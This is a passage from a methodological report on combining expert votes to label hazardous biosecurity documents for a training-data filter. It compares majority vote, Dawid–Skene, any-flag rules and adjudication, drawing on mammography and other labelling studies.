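2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate the share of hazardous documents, as well as each expert's recall and false-flag rate.
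3. Use Bayes' rule with these rates to calculate a new probability of hazard for every document.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

From the second round on, each document counts as partly hazardous and partly harmless. An expert's recall is then the total hazard probability of the documents they flagged, divided by the total for all the documents they reviewed.

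In the three-expert example, majority vote marks 161 documents as hazardous. Each expert flagged 125 of them, so the first estimate of each expert's recall is 77%. Each also flagged 450 of the other 9,839 documents, a false-flag rate of 4.6%. With these rates, Bayes' rule gives documents with two flags a 53% chance of being hazardous, whereas majority vote treated them as certainly hazardous.

| Round | Estimated share of hazardous documents | Estimated recall | Estimated false-flag rate | Probability of hazard with two flags |
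|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 77% | 4.6% | 53% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 74% | 4.8% | 46% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 74% | 4.9% | 44% |
| Final | 1.0% | 80% | 5.0% | 35% |

The estimates eventually reach the true values, although the method has no access to the correct labels. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm, expectation–maximisation, as "slow but sure". In this idealised example, the votes occur exactly as often as the probabilities predict and the experts' errors are independent.

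On real data, the gains are smaller and less consistent. Singer and colleagues compared aggregation methods on 16 crowdsourced datasets with two classes. On average, majority vote found 73% of the items in the rarer class and Dawid–Skene found 81%. The gap was wider on the 11 datasets with at least ten votes per item (73% against 83%), but there was almost no difference on the two with fewer than five (69% against 68%). Two datasets are weak evidence, but a developer labelling hazardous documents will probably also have fewer than five votes per document, because expert time is expensive.

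A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gives a more favourable result for small panels. With three votes per item, majority vote labelled 81.2% of items correctly and Dawid–Skene 88.2%. Two of the twelve simulated annotators were adversarial, meaning that they were wrong more often than chance. When mediocre annotators replaced them, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to about three percentage points. A simpler rule that gives each annotator a single reliability weight was only as accurate as majority vote. With three votes, these weights can rarely change the result, because one annotator has to outweigh the other two combined. In a further run, where annotators' errors depended on an item's true class, Dawid–Skene's lead over majority vote grew to at least 8.7 percentage points because it estimates separate error rates for the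 two classes.

### Where the estimates go wrong

A fixed panel needs at least three reviewers per document to estimate their error rates from their votes alone. Two reviewers can produce four patterns of votes, and the frequencies of three patterns determine the fourth. That gives three numbers to estimate five unknowns, which are the share of hazardous documents and two error rates for each reviewer. Labeling more documents would not fix this. Three reviewers provide seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but not to check whether the reviewers' errors are independent.

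An expert's recall is also hard to estimate when hazardous documents are rare. If 1% of documents are hazardous, an expert who reads 1,000 of them will see about ten hazardous ones. Catching eight of ten is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if the developer knows which ten are hazardous. Developers can improve these estimates by adding documents whose hazard labels they have already settled. Singer and colleagues tested a version of Dawid–Skene that learned error rates from such known answers, but it still performed worse than their own method on the most imbalanced datasets.

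Singer and colleagues' method also estimates how difficult each item is, separately for each class, and it recovered 86% of the rarer class on average. On a product-classification dataset with three votes per item, it recovered 83% of the rarer class, compared with 64% for Dawid–Skene. However, its F1 score averaged over both classes was lower (0.71 versus 0.84), which implies that it produced many more false flags.

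Shared errors are more dangerous because the estimates of reviewer accuracy can look excellent when they are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are hazardous. The virologist and both generalists flag the 20 that are obviously dangerous, but only the virologist recognises and flags the other 80. Nobody flags a harmless document. The generalists therefore agree with each other on every document, and the explanation that best fits the votes is that they are always right. Dawid–Skene would estimate that only 20 documents are hazardous and that the virologist has a false-flag rate of 8%. It would give the 80 subtle documents a hazard probability of zero.

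The method succeeds in the earlier virology batch because each generalist there independently recognises a random fifth of the hazardous papers. Real generalists would mostly recognise the same obvious papers, which is closer to the case in which the method fails. Language models used as reviewers are likely to share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that they share pretraining data and model families, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 51 test items that all nine of its models got wrong.

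Passonneau and Carpenter add that the method cannot separate true answers from false ones if too many annotators are adversarial. A panel of biosecurity experts can cause the same problem without meaning to if most of its members share a misconception about a particular topic.

When experts differ only in how much risk they accept, their estimated error rates reflect that difference rather than mistakes. The method treats the strictest expert as often flagging harmless documents and the most lenient as often missing hazardous ones, and it weights their votes accordingly. The votes alone do not show whether an expert flags more documents because of greater knowledge or greater caution. Before discounting an expert with a high estimated false-flag rate, a developer should have someone who knows the subject read a sample of the documents that only that expert flagged.

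## Flagging a document when any one expert objects

Under the any-flag rule, one expert's flag is enough, so the developer doesn't have to decide which expert to trust. In the example where only the virologist recognised 80 of the 100 hazardous documents, majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method both miss those 80. The any-flag rule catches all 100, even if the developer doesn't know that the virologist is the specialist.

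The other argument for the rule is that missing a hazardous document may do far more harm than losing a harmless one. If a filter removes one harmless paper on viral evolution, a language model can still learn the subject from the remaining papers. A missed document might contain the one step that someone trying to build a weapon could not work out. Nobody has measured either harm, but a developer can calculate how much larger the first would have to be to justify the rule.

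### How much worse a miss has to be

Suppose that missing a hazardous document is c times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Switching from majority vote to the any-flag rule raises both the recall of the labels, r, and their false-flag rate, f. The switch is worthwhile if

c > ((1 − π) / π) × (f_any − f_majority) / (r_any − r_majority),

where π is again the share of documents that are hazardous. In the three-expert example, the switch adds 13.5 percentage points to the false-flag rate and 9.6 to recall, so the last fraction is 1.41. Multiplying it by 99, the number of harmless documents for every hazardous one, gives the break-even value of about 140 from the previous section.

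The break-even value depends heavily on how rare hazardous documents are and on who is on the panel. The second row below uses the earlier panel of one virologist and two generalists.

| Panel | 1 in 1,000 hazardous | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally good experts | 1,409 | 140 | 13 |
| One virologist and two generalists | 222 | 22 | 2 |

The case for the any-flag rule is therefore much stronger when one reviewer knows more than the others. With equal experts, majority vote already catches most hazardous documents, so the any-flag rule can catch few more. With the mixed panel, majority vote catches only a third of them. But a developer who knows which reviewer is the virologist can do better than the any-flag rule by using her labels alone, unless a miss is at least 23 times as bad as a false flag when 1 in 10 documents is hazardous, or at least 255 times as bad when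 1 in 100 is.

The formula weights all misses equally and all lost papers equally, which isn't quite right. Losing one paper about a family of viruses would barely affect a model, but losing one in seven of those papers might make it noticeably worse at virology. Documents that only one expert flags may also be less dangerous on average than those that every expert flags, which would reduce the benefit of catching them.

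### Larger panels and stricter labels

Adding competent reviewers mainly makes the labels stricter under the any-flag rule, whereas it makes them more accurate under majority vote. The table shows this, along with the results of requiring two flags, for experts who each catch 80% of hazardous documents and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors.

| Experts | One flag: hazardous caught | One flag: harmless flagged | Two flags: hazardous caught | Two flags: harmless flagged |
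|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | 14% | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 23% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 40% | over 99.99% | 8.6% |

Three experts already catch nearly every hazardous document, so expanding the panel to ten adds almost only false flags. A developer who uses this rule should give every document the same number of reviewers. Otherwise, documents with more reviewers will look more hazardous, and the classifier may learn to recognise whatever those documents have in common.

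Real experts do not err independently, which weakens both effects. If they shared all their errors, adding a second and third expert would change neither rate. Suppose instead that half of each expert's errors are shared, so that all three miss the same 10% of hazardous documents and wrongly flag the same 2.5% of harmless ones. The any-flag rule then has a recall of 90% instead of 99%, and a false-flag rate of 10% instead of 14%. Compared with one expert, the panel gains about half as much recall and adds about half as many false flags as it would if errors were independent.

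Under the any-flag rule, a developer's labels can mostly reflect one very cautious reviewer's tolerance for risk. If the strict reviewer from the previous section, who flags 30% of harmless documents, replaced one of the three experts, the rule would mark 37% of harmless documents as hazardous, and the strict reviewer would have flagged four-fifths of those. Majority vote would mark only 3%. Replacing the strict reviewer would change the developer's labels more than any other decision about the panel.

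Greene and colleagues' calculation for the two iGEM projects that some of their experts wanted to stop shows the same sensitivity. Two of eight experts wanted to stop the insect project. If that proportion holds among experts in general, the probability that five randomly chosen reviewers include nobody who would stop it is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or 23.7%. For the psilocybin project, which one of eight wanted to stop, it is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or 51.3%.

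Under the any-flag rule, two separately chosen panels would therefore disagree about the psilocybin project about half the time, compared with about 3% of the time under majority vote. Panels using majority vote disagree just as often when experts are evenly divided, but panels of five using the any-flag rule disagree most often about documents that only about one expert in eight would flag. These percentages are rough, since one or two dissenters among eight people could reflect quite different shares of all experts.

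### The unilateralist's curse, reversed

Biosecurity researchers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for what happens when any one member of a group can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne variant of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The information gets out even though nobody in the group is selfish or reckless, because the person with the most favourable view of publishing it makes the decision.

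In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The false-flag rates of 14%, 23% and 40% above come from this formula. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the probability that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50%.

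Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also arises when any one person can block an initiative, "with merely the sign reversed". The any-flag rule gives every reviewer such a veto over keeping a document in the corpus. The most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, so the panel will remove too many documents even if no reviewer is biased. The unanimity rule keeps a document if any one expert considers it harmless, so it has the original form of the curse and keeps too many documents.

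One remedy is for each reviewer with a veto to allow for the rule by asking how valuable the document would be if her own estimate were the lowest on the panel. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true values and the errors have the same spread and the average value is zero. If their result is reversed to apply to vetoes, each of two reviewers should flag a document only if its estimated value is more than 0.54 standard deviations below zero, and each of four only if it is more than one standard deviation below. They doubt that people can make such adjustments reliably. They also consider discussion and majority vote, and in their five-person example majority vote comes close to the best possible result. That example assumes that all five people are equally well informed, which is the case where the any-flag rule helps least.

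The model also shows how a developer could count caution twice. Each reviewer estimates a net value, in which she has already weighed a possible catastrophe against the loss to science. If the developer then applies the any-flag rule because missing a hazardous document could do so much harm, the labels will be stricter than even a cautious panel intended. The harm from misses is a better argument for the rule if reviewers answer a narrower question, such as whether the document contains a usable method, and the developer weighs harms against benefits when choosing the rule.

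### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast cancer screening is the best-measured example of the any-flag rule. In many countries, two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. (Radiologists call this "recall", but this report uses the word only in its earlier sense.) Cancer is rare among the women screened, just as hazardous documents are rare in a corpus. But unlike hazard labels, the radiologists' decisions can be checked independently against later tests and diagnoses.

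Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's decision, and the programme called the woman back if either flagged it. The first reader's flags alone led to 616 cancer diagnoses and 2,312 false alarms. The second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, or about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer. When the total includes cancers that came to light within about two years, these figures imply that recall, the share of cancers caught, rose from 71% to 81%.

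The readers' judgments overlapped. The first reader missed 250 of the 866 known cancers. A second reader with the same accuracy but independent errors would have found about 178 of these and raised about 2,260 new false alarms. Both numbers were much lower in practice, but false alarms fell further, so the any-flag rule gave a better trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms than the independence formula predicts. With hazard labels, the rule could do worse than the formula predicts if experts miss the same subtle documents but are cautious about different subjects. A developer can only find out by having experts label documents whose status is already settled.

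The extra cancers also tended to be less serious. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues cite research suggesting that some low-grade tumours would never have harmed the patient. They also caution that radiologists might read differently without a second reader to catch what they miss. Experts labelling documents might likewise flag more or less readily if they know that one flag decides the label.

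*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) compared several rules on the same 106,093 mammograms. Two radiographers, the technicians who take the images, also judged each mammogram and reported a joint opinion.

| Readers and rule | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1.24% | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, after discussing disagreements | 1.36% | 68.6% |
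| Two radiologists, either one flags | 1.39% | 68.8% |
| One radiologist or the radiographers flag | 1.96% | 75.2% |
| Either radiologist or the radiographers flag | 2.04% | 76.9% |

Discussion made almost no difference. It avoided 25 call-backs and led to one missed cancer. But the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, which probably prevented some disagreements, and a woman was still called back if either radiologist wanted it after the discussion. The procedure was closer to an any-flag rule with a chance to reconsider than to a majority vote.

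Each added reader helped less. Under the any-flag rule, a second radiologist added about four call-backs for each extra cancer found, and the radiographers added about eleven.

Duijm and colleagues also found evidence that a specialist may see what others miss. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. But readers who caught more cancers also tended to call more women back, so some of the difference between readers may reflect caution rather than skill.

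When a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, call-backs can fall sharply. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers one year of data from 33 English centres and 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to call back 4.76% of the women, and at least one reader wanted to call back 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the figure to 4.08%, lower than for the first reader alone. Of the 7,055 cancers detected, 627 were flagged only by the second reader. These counts leave out any cancers that the arbitrators wrongly dismissed, so they do not show how much arbitration lowered recall.

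These figures will not apply directly to other panels. Taylor and Potts (2008) found in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* that the effect of a second reader on call-backs varied considerably even among mammography studies.

### Training on doubtful cases as positives

The mammography studies measure the decisions of panels, but a developer also needs to know how the labels affect a classifier. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) is an early test of this on chest X-rays. The team used software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports on 224,316 images, marking each finding as positive, negative or, for instance when a report described it as "possible", uncertain. They then trained classifiers that differed only in whether they counted uncertain findings as positive or negative, and tested them on 200 studies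 that three radiologists had labelled by majority vote.

Counting doubt as positive worked better for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.811 when doubt counted as negative. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) Counting doubt as negative scored higher for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, with an AUC of 0.932 compared with 0.899, but this difference was not statistically significant.

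Irvin and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Radiologists often wrote that an image might show "atelectasis versus consolidation", so the software marked both as uncertain. The expert panel often decided that such images showed atelectasis but not consolidation. Consolidation also had nearly twice as many uncertain labels as positive ones, so counting them all as positive meant that most of the classifier's positive examples of it were doubtful.

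Later research has continued to treat uncertain labels as a separate problem. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) included them in its training method, and *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still starts from the five treatments that Irvin and colleagues compared.

An uncertain label in CheXpert records one radiologist's hedged wording, not disagreement among several, and AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks cases. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer should examine the disputed documents before choosing a rule. Closer review of a sample might show that most documents that only one expert flagged for synthesis methods are hazardous, while most that only one expert flagged for epidemiology are not. In that case, the any-flag rule may suit the first subject but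 not the second. Irvin and colleagues similarly chose the best treatment of uncertain labels for each finding separately in their final model.

### Two flags, or one flag and a second look

With five independent experts, a developer can require two flags, a threshold between one flag and a majority. This rule catches 99.3% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless ones. It does better on both measures than the any-flag rule with three experts, but it takes two more readings per document. If one document in 100 is hazardous, requiring two flags is better than requiring a majority of five when a miss is at least 41 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring only one of the five to flag a document is better than requiring two only when a miss is more than about 3,150 times as bad.

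That last figure depends on the experts being equally good. A two-flag rule would discard most of the flags that only the virologist raises, and those flags are the main reason to consider the any-flag rule.

Another option is to have a single flag trigger a second review instead of deciding the label. In the three-expert example, about 1,350 of the 10,000 documents have exactly one flag. A fourth expert, as accurate and independent as the others, could label only those, while documents with two or three flags would count as hazardous.

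| Rule | Hazardous documents caught (of 100) | Harmless documents flagged (of 9,900) | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 89.6 | 72 | 30,000 |
| One flag and a second review | 97.3 | 139 | 31,350 |
| Any flag of three | 99.2 | 1,412 | 30,000 |

The second review recovers most of the recall that majority vote loses, avoids 90% of the false flags that the any-flag rule produces, and adds 4.5% to the reading. Its accuracy again depends on the reviewer's expertise. A generalist who catches 20% of hazardous virology papers would dismiss most of the virologist's correct flags, so the reviewer should know the subject or at least see the reason for the flag.

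In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists score each mammogram from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher from either one sends it to joint review. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers data on 487,118 women. Of the 3,024 cancers detected at screening, 697 (23%) had a flag from only one radiologist, so a rule that required both flags would have missed them.

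The reviewers called back 19,780 women and dismissed the mammograms of 30,242. Within two years, 117 of the dismissed women had a cancer diagnosis. Calling back all the dismissed women would have meant about 260 extra call-backs for each of those cancers, though some of the tumours may not have been visible at the time. Another 277 cancers appeared at the next screening, and including them lowers the figure to about 77. For comparison, the AuntMinnie radiology news article *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* reports an estimate from English screening of 80 to 84 extra call-backs for each cancer that would otherwise appear between screenings.

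Norwegian radiologists can reasonably flag a "probably benign" image because a flag leads only to another look. Experts who know that a flag will remove a document may hold back their doubts. Developers who want to hear those doubts should therefore keep the consequence of a flag mild, or let experts grade their flags. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues examined a graded system for mammograms, in which a third reader settles only the disputed flags that express low suspicion. This reduced call-backs without reducing the number of cancers detected. For documents, a strong flag could settle the label alone, and a weak one could require a second reviewer's support.

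Any rule that counts flags also requires experts to vote without seeing one another's votes. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers who can see the first decision tend to copy it, especially when the first reader wants to call the woman back. A copied flag makes no difference under the any-flag rule, since the document already has one, but under a two-flag rule it gets the document labelled hazardous on one expert's opinion, without the review that a lone flag would have triggered.

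## Expert adjudication of disputed documents

Sending a document with one flag to a second reviewer is a simple form of adjudication. Medical researchers generally regard a stricter form, full consensus among specialists, as the best available standard. But Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* that few people had compared it with the alternatives.

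### Four ways to settle a dispute

In the procedure that requires the fewest readings, two experts read every document and a third reads only those on which they disagree. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* describes this procedure for chest X-rays that might show tuberculosis. The labels are the same as under a majority vote of three, because a third vote cannot change the result when the first two agree. In the earlier example with three equally good experts and 10,000 documents, the third expert would read about 970, which cuts the total from 30,000 readings to about 21,000. The developer still has two or three votes per document, but loses the information a third vote would add when the first two agree. For example, a document that both experts flag has a 72% chance of being hazardous, and a third vote would have raised that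 to 98% or lowered it to 35%.

Alternatively, a senior expert decides every disputed document alone, with or without seeing the earlier votes and reasons. Her decision stands even if the panel split four to one. This takes no more readings than a tie-break, but the senior expert has to do them all, and her time is scarce. Suppose two ordinary experts read the 10,000 documents, and the senior expert correctly labels 95% of the disputed hazardous ones and mislabels 1% of the disputed harmless ones. The final labels then have a recall of 94%, compared with 90% for majority vote, and mark 34 harmless documents as hazardous instead of 72.

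A panel can also discuss its disputed documents to try to reach agreement. Its members first vote separately, then read each other's votes and reasons and vote again, for as many rounds as the developer allows. The developer needs a fallback, such as majority vote, for documents that remain in dispute. This procedure takes the most expert time, since several people reread each disputed document, but it can also produce the fullest record.

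Finally, the developer can discard disputed documents and train only on those where the experts agreed. This requires no further readings, but it wastes the readings already done on the discarded documents.

All four procedures allow the developer to keep the original votes, but not everyone does. For *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians discussed 110 images until they agreed on each diagnosis, and the researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can now tell which diagnoses were difficult. Written reasons are also useful later. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), non-specialists who read experts' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who only learned which of their answers were wrong. A developer could train new reviewers in the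 same way.

### What discussion changes

Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every image on which they had disagreed. They concluded that 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their original grades had identified 185 of these, a recall of 88%, while the individual specialists had identified between 74% and 82%. Compared with the majority vote, discussion added 25 positives and removed ten.

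Many of the added cases had probably been overlooked. Krause and colleagues examined 193 disagreements between the specialists' consensus and the majority vote of three other eye doctors. In 69 of them, the majority had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 were about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. The specialists found that the written definitions of the grades were ambiguous in places. Once they agreed on more precise definitions, many of their initial disagreements disappeared.

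The 88% figure is probably too favourable to majority vote. The specialists did not re-examine images they had all agreed on, so an image still counted as healthy if all three had missed the disease in it. The figure also compares the specialists' first opinions with their own later ones, so it doesn't show that the later ones were right.

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, ran a better test by giving 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels of three radiologists. If discussion brings a panel closer to the truth, the two panels should agree with each other more often after discussing than before. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

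| Finding | Single radiologists | Majority vote | Any flag | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

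Radiologists disagreed about fractures mainly because some had overlooked them. When one pointed out a fracture, the others nearly always accepted it, so the any-flag rule did as well as discussion without the extra work. With oedema, they disagreed about how much fluid was enough to count. Discussion helped most here, but the two panels still agreed poorly. Discussion did not help with nodules or pneumothorax, and the two panels reached opposite conclusions about a possible pneumothorax on one X-ray after discussing it.

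Discussion can also bring in evidence that a vote cannot. In one case, two of three radiologists thought a heart was normal in size. The third compared its width with the width of the chest and convinced them that it was enlarged. A virologist who can explain why a method matters could change a hazard label in the same way.

Other disputes persist after adjudication. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), 36 experts, mostly sleep technologists, worked in panels of three to sort 10,349 half-minute segments of sleep recordings into five stages. They disagreed on 4,543. Each expert then reviewed the panel's disputed segments once, after reading any reasons colleagues had already given, and had to cite a guideline rule. This increased the number of readings by up to 44%, and 37% of the disputed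 segments still had no agreed label. More rounds might have helped, since the first expert to reconsider had no chance to answer the other two. Duggan and colleagues' radiologists all voted again in every round and resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds.

Schaekermann and colleagues found that the experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines affected how often experts disagreed and whether they could resolve their disagreements. In a pilot session, some disputes ended without argument once the experts changed how the screen displayed the signals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a similar result for a test of language models' answers to medical questions. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty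 had no measurable effect. However, these avoidable problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Before paying for adjudication, a developer should check that every reviewer saw the whole document and understood the definition the same way. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* describes a study whose readers attended a joint session on definitions before they started reading and were assigned X-rays by specialty. Both steps would be inexpensive when labeling documents for hazards.

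### Deference and group polarisation

Experts may also agree because they defer to a colleague. When Schaekermann and colleagues' pilot panel met in person, the discussion sometimes favoured members who were the most dominant or seemed the most expert. Moving to a video call did not remove the problem. For the main study, the team had the experts argue in writing, with their names and backgrounds hidden. Duggan and colleagues' radiologists also held their discussions anonymously.

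Deference can improve labels if the dominant person knows the subject best, but the person with the highest status does not always know the most about a particular method. The risk of deferring to the wrong person seems greatest when a panel mixes ranks. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, teams of a specialist and at least one trainee agreed on labels together. They could check their labels against CT scans, but people reviewing hazardous documents usually have no such test.

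Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking. If four of five reviewers are somewhat cautious, a discussion might leave the panel stricter than its average member was at the start. This does not always happen. When only one radiologist on Duggan and colleagues' panels had seen a fracture, the panel usually moved towards that radiologist's view, because the others could look again and see it. Polarisation seems more likely when reviewers have no such evidence to recheck, as in a dispute over how much risk to accept. Developers can look for it by comparing the panel's first votes with its final labels, or by giving some documents to a second panel.

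### Two attorneys and a disclosure exemption

The closest experiment to labelling hazardous documents comes from freedom-of-information law, which lets US agencies withhold passages that record internal deliberation before a decision. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021), two attorneys separately decided whether this exemption applied to each of 447 paragraphs from White House files. They disagreed on 75 paragraphs, with a kappa of 0.67. One attorney had marked 69 of these as exempt, and the other had marked the remaining six.

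After discussion, the reviewers agreed that 62 of the 75 disputed documents were exempt. The any-flag rule would have marked all 75 as exempt, so the discussion removed only 13 flags. Reviewer A changed 60 labels and Reviewer B changed 15, so the consensus was much closer to B's original standard.

This does not show that B was right. Many of the disputed paragraphs came from "talking points", notes for officials about to speak in public, and courts have disagreed about whether the exemption covers these. The attorneys agreed on a convention, which usefully made their labels more consistent, but two other attorneys could reasonably have chosen the opposite one.

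Baron and colleagues then trained classifiers on the 447 paragraphs, using either B's own labels or the consensus labels, and tested them on 1,824 other paragraphs that A had labelled. Three types of classifier had F1 scores of 0.52 to 0.53 when trained on B's labels and 0.51 to 0.53 when trained on the consensus labels. Marking every paragraph as exempt would have scored 0.48. The best classifier trained on A's labels scored 0.78 on the 447 paragraphs, whether it was tested against B's labels or the consensus.

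The consensus labels were therefore not measurably better than one reviewer's labels. This is weak evidence against adjudication, because the consensus differed from B's labels on only 15 paragraphs. Classifiers did much better when the same reviewer labeled both the training and test data, with top scores of 0.82 for B and 0.70 for A. Some of that advantage comes from testing on similar files, and A's classifiers also had more training data.

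### When the dispute is about acceptable risk

Adjudication can correct a careless error or share knowledge that only one expert has, but a dispute about risk tolerance has no right answer.

Suppose a senior expert with a threshold of 3 settles every dispute among the five earlier experts, whose thresholds were 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The final labels are the same ones she would have given alone. The panel only reduces her reading, since she can skip the documents with a risk of 1 or 5, on which all five experts agree.

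A single adjudicator's threshold for acceptable risk may be sensible, and applying it throughout is more consistent than letting the threshold vary with who is on the panel. But the developer then sets the threshold through the choice of adjudicator. Writing a threshold into the instructions beforehand would avoid this.

### What consensus leaves out

Marshall and colleagues included a prompt in BioTIER, a test of AI models, only by consensus. A model should refuse 398 of the 542 prompts when ordinary users ask, and answer the other 144. Consensus suits such a test because a wrong response is then clearly the model's error.

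It also tends to exclude the questions specialists would disagree on most. The set includes harmless questions about risky topics, which Marshall and colleagues call "close-to-boundary", but only if the reviewers agreed that they belonged there. They describe the boundary itself as currently a gradient. Prompt writers can reword a disputed question until everyone accepts it, but a developer cannot reword the documents in a training corpus. The filter will have to score disputed documents whether or not it was trained on any.

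Requiring consensus on training labels means discarding disputed documents. In the three-expert example, this removes 48% of the hazardous documents but only 14% of the harmless ones. Of the remaining documents labelled hazardous, 98% really are. But the hazardous documents left for training would, in practice, mostly be the obvious ones.

Okasa, de León and colleagues (2024), in *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports*, compared classifiers trained on majority labels for all the training sentences with classifiers trained only on sentences with unanimous labels. Three annotators had judged whether each of 3,000 sentences belonged to any of twelve categories, such as criticism or comments on feasibility. Training only on unanimous sentences hardly changed the average F1 score (0.84, compared with 0.85 for all sentences), but it raised precision in eleven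 of the twelve categories and lowered recall in eight. For feasibility, recall fell from 71% to 55%.

A developer mainly worried about missing hazardous documents would not want that trade-off. Some of the loss may be recoverable, because Okasa and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a lower one would have caught more. The effect may also be larger or smaller for hazard labels, because the annotators were academics judging ordinary prose.

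### Errors that nobody disputes

Adjudicating only disputed documents leaves every unanimous mistake uncorrected. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the two generalists miss the same 80 hazardous ones. Because they agree on those 80, a virologist who only settles their disputes would never see them.

The simplest remedy is to put the virologist on the first panel. Otherwise, the developer can ask her to read a random sample of the documents that nobody flagged. About 8% of these are hazardous, so a sample of 50 would contain about four, with only about a 1% chance of containing none. A sample of this size would reveal a large shared blind spot but usually miss a small one. If only one unflagged document in 1,000 were hazardous, the sample would contain no hazardous documents about 95% of the time.

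### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose 1% of documents are hazardous and a developer can pay for 30,000 readings. Each expert again catches 80% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and the experts' errors are independent. Adjudicating a document takes as much time as six readings, enough for two rounds of discussion among three people. Adjudication correctly labels 95% of the hazardous documents sent to it and 99% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy of adjudication is the least certain.

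| Plan | Documents labelled | Hazardous, labelled hazardous | Hazardous, labelled harmless | Harmless, labelled hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 30,000 | 240 | 60 | 1,485 |
| One expert, then adjudicate every flag | 22,305 | 170 | 54 | 11 |
| Two experts, and a third breaks ties | 14,304 | 128 | 15 | 103 |
| Two experts, then adjudicate disputes | 11,612 | 110 | 7 | 40 |

With one expert per document, the developer gets the largest number of hazardous examples, but wrong flags outnumber correct ones by six to one. Adjudicating every flag removes nearly all of the wrong ones and still produces more correct hazardous examples than either plan with two experts. But under this plan, 24% of the hazardous documents in the sample get a harmless label, compared with 6% when two experts read everything and the developer adjudicates their disputes.

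The effect of those misses depends on whether they are random. If experts miss hazardous documents at random, the classifier will tend to score all hazardous documents somewhat lower, and the developer can compensate by lowering the removal threshold. If experts consistently miss one subtle kind, the classifier learns to treat that kind as harmless. The first reader's knowledge therefore matters more than the adjudicator's. If the first reader is a generalist who catches 20% of hazardous virology papers, adjudicating every flag cannot raise recall above 20%.

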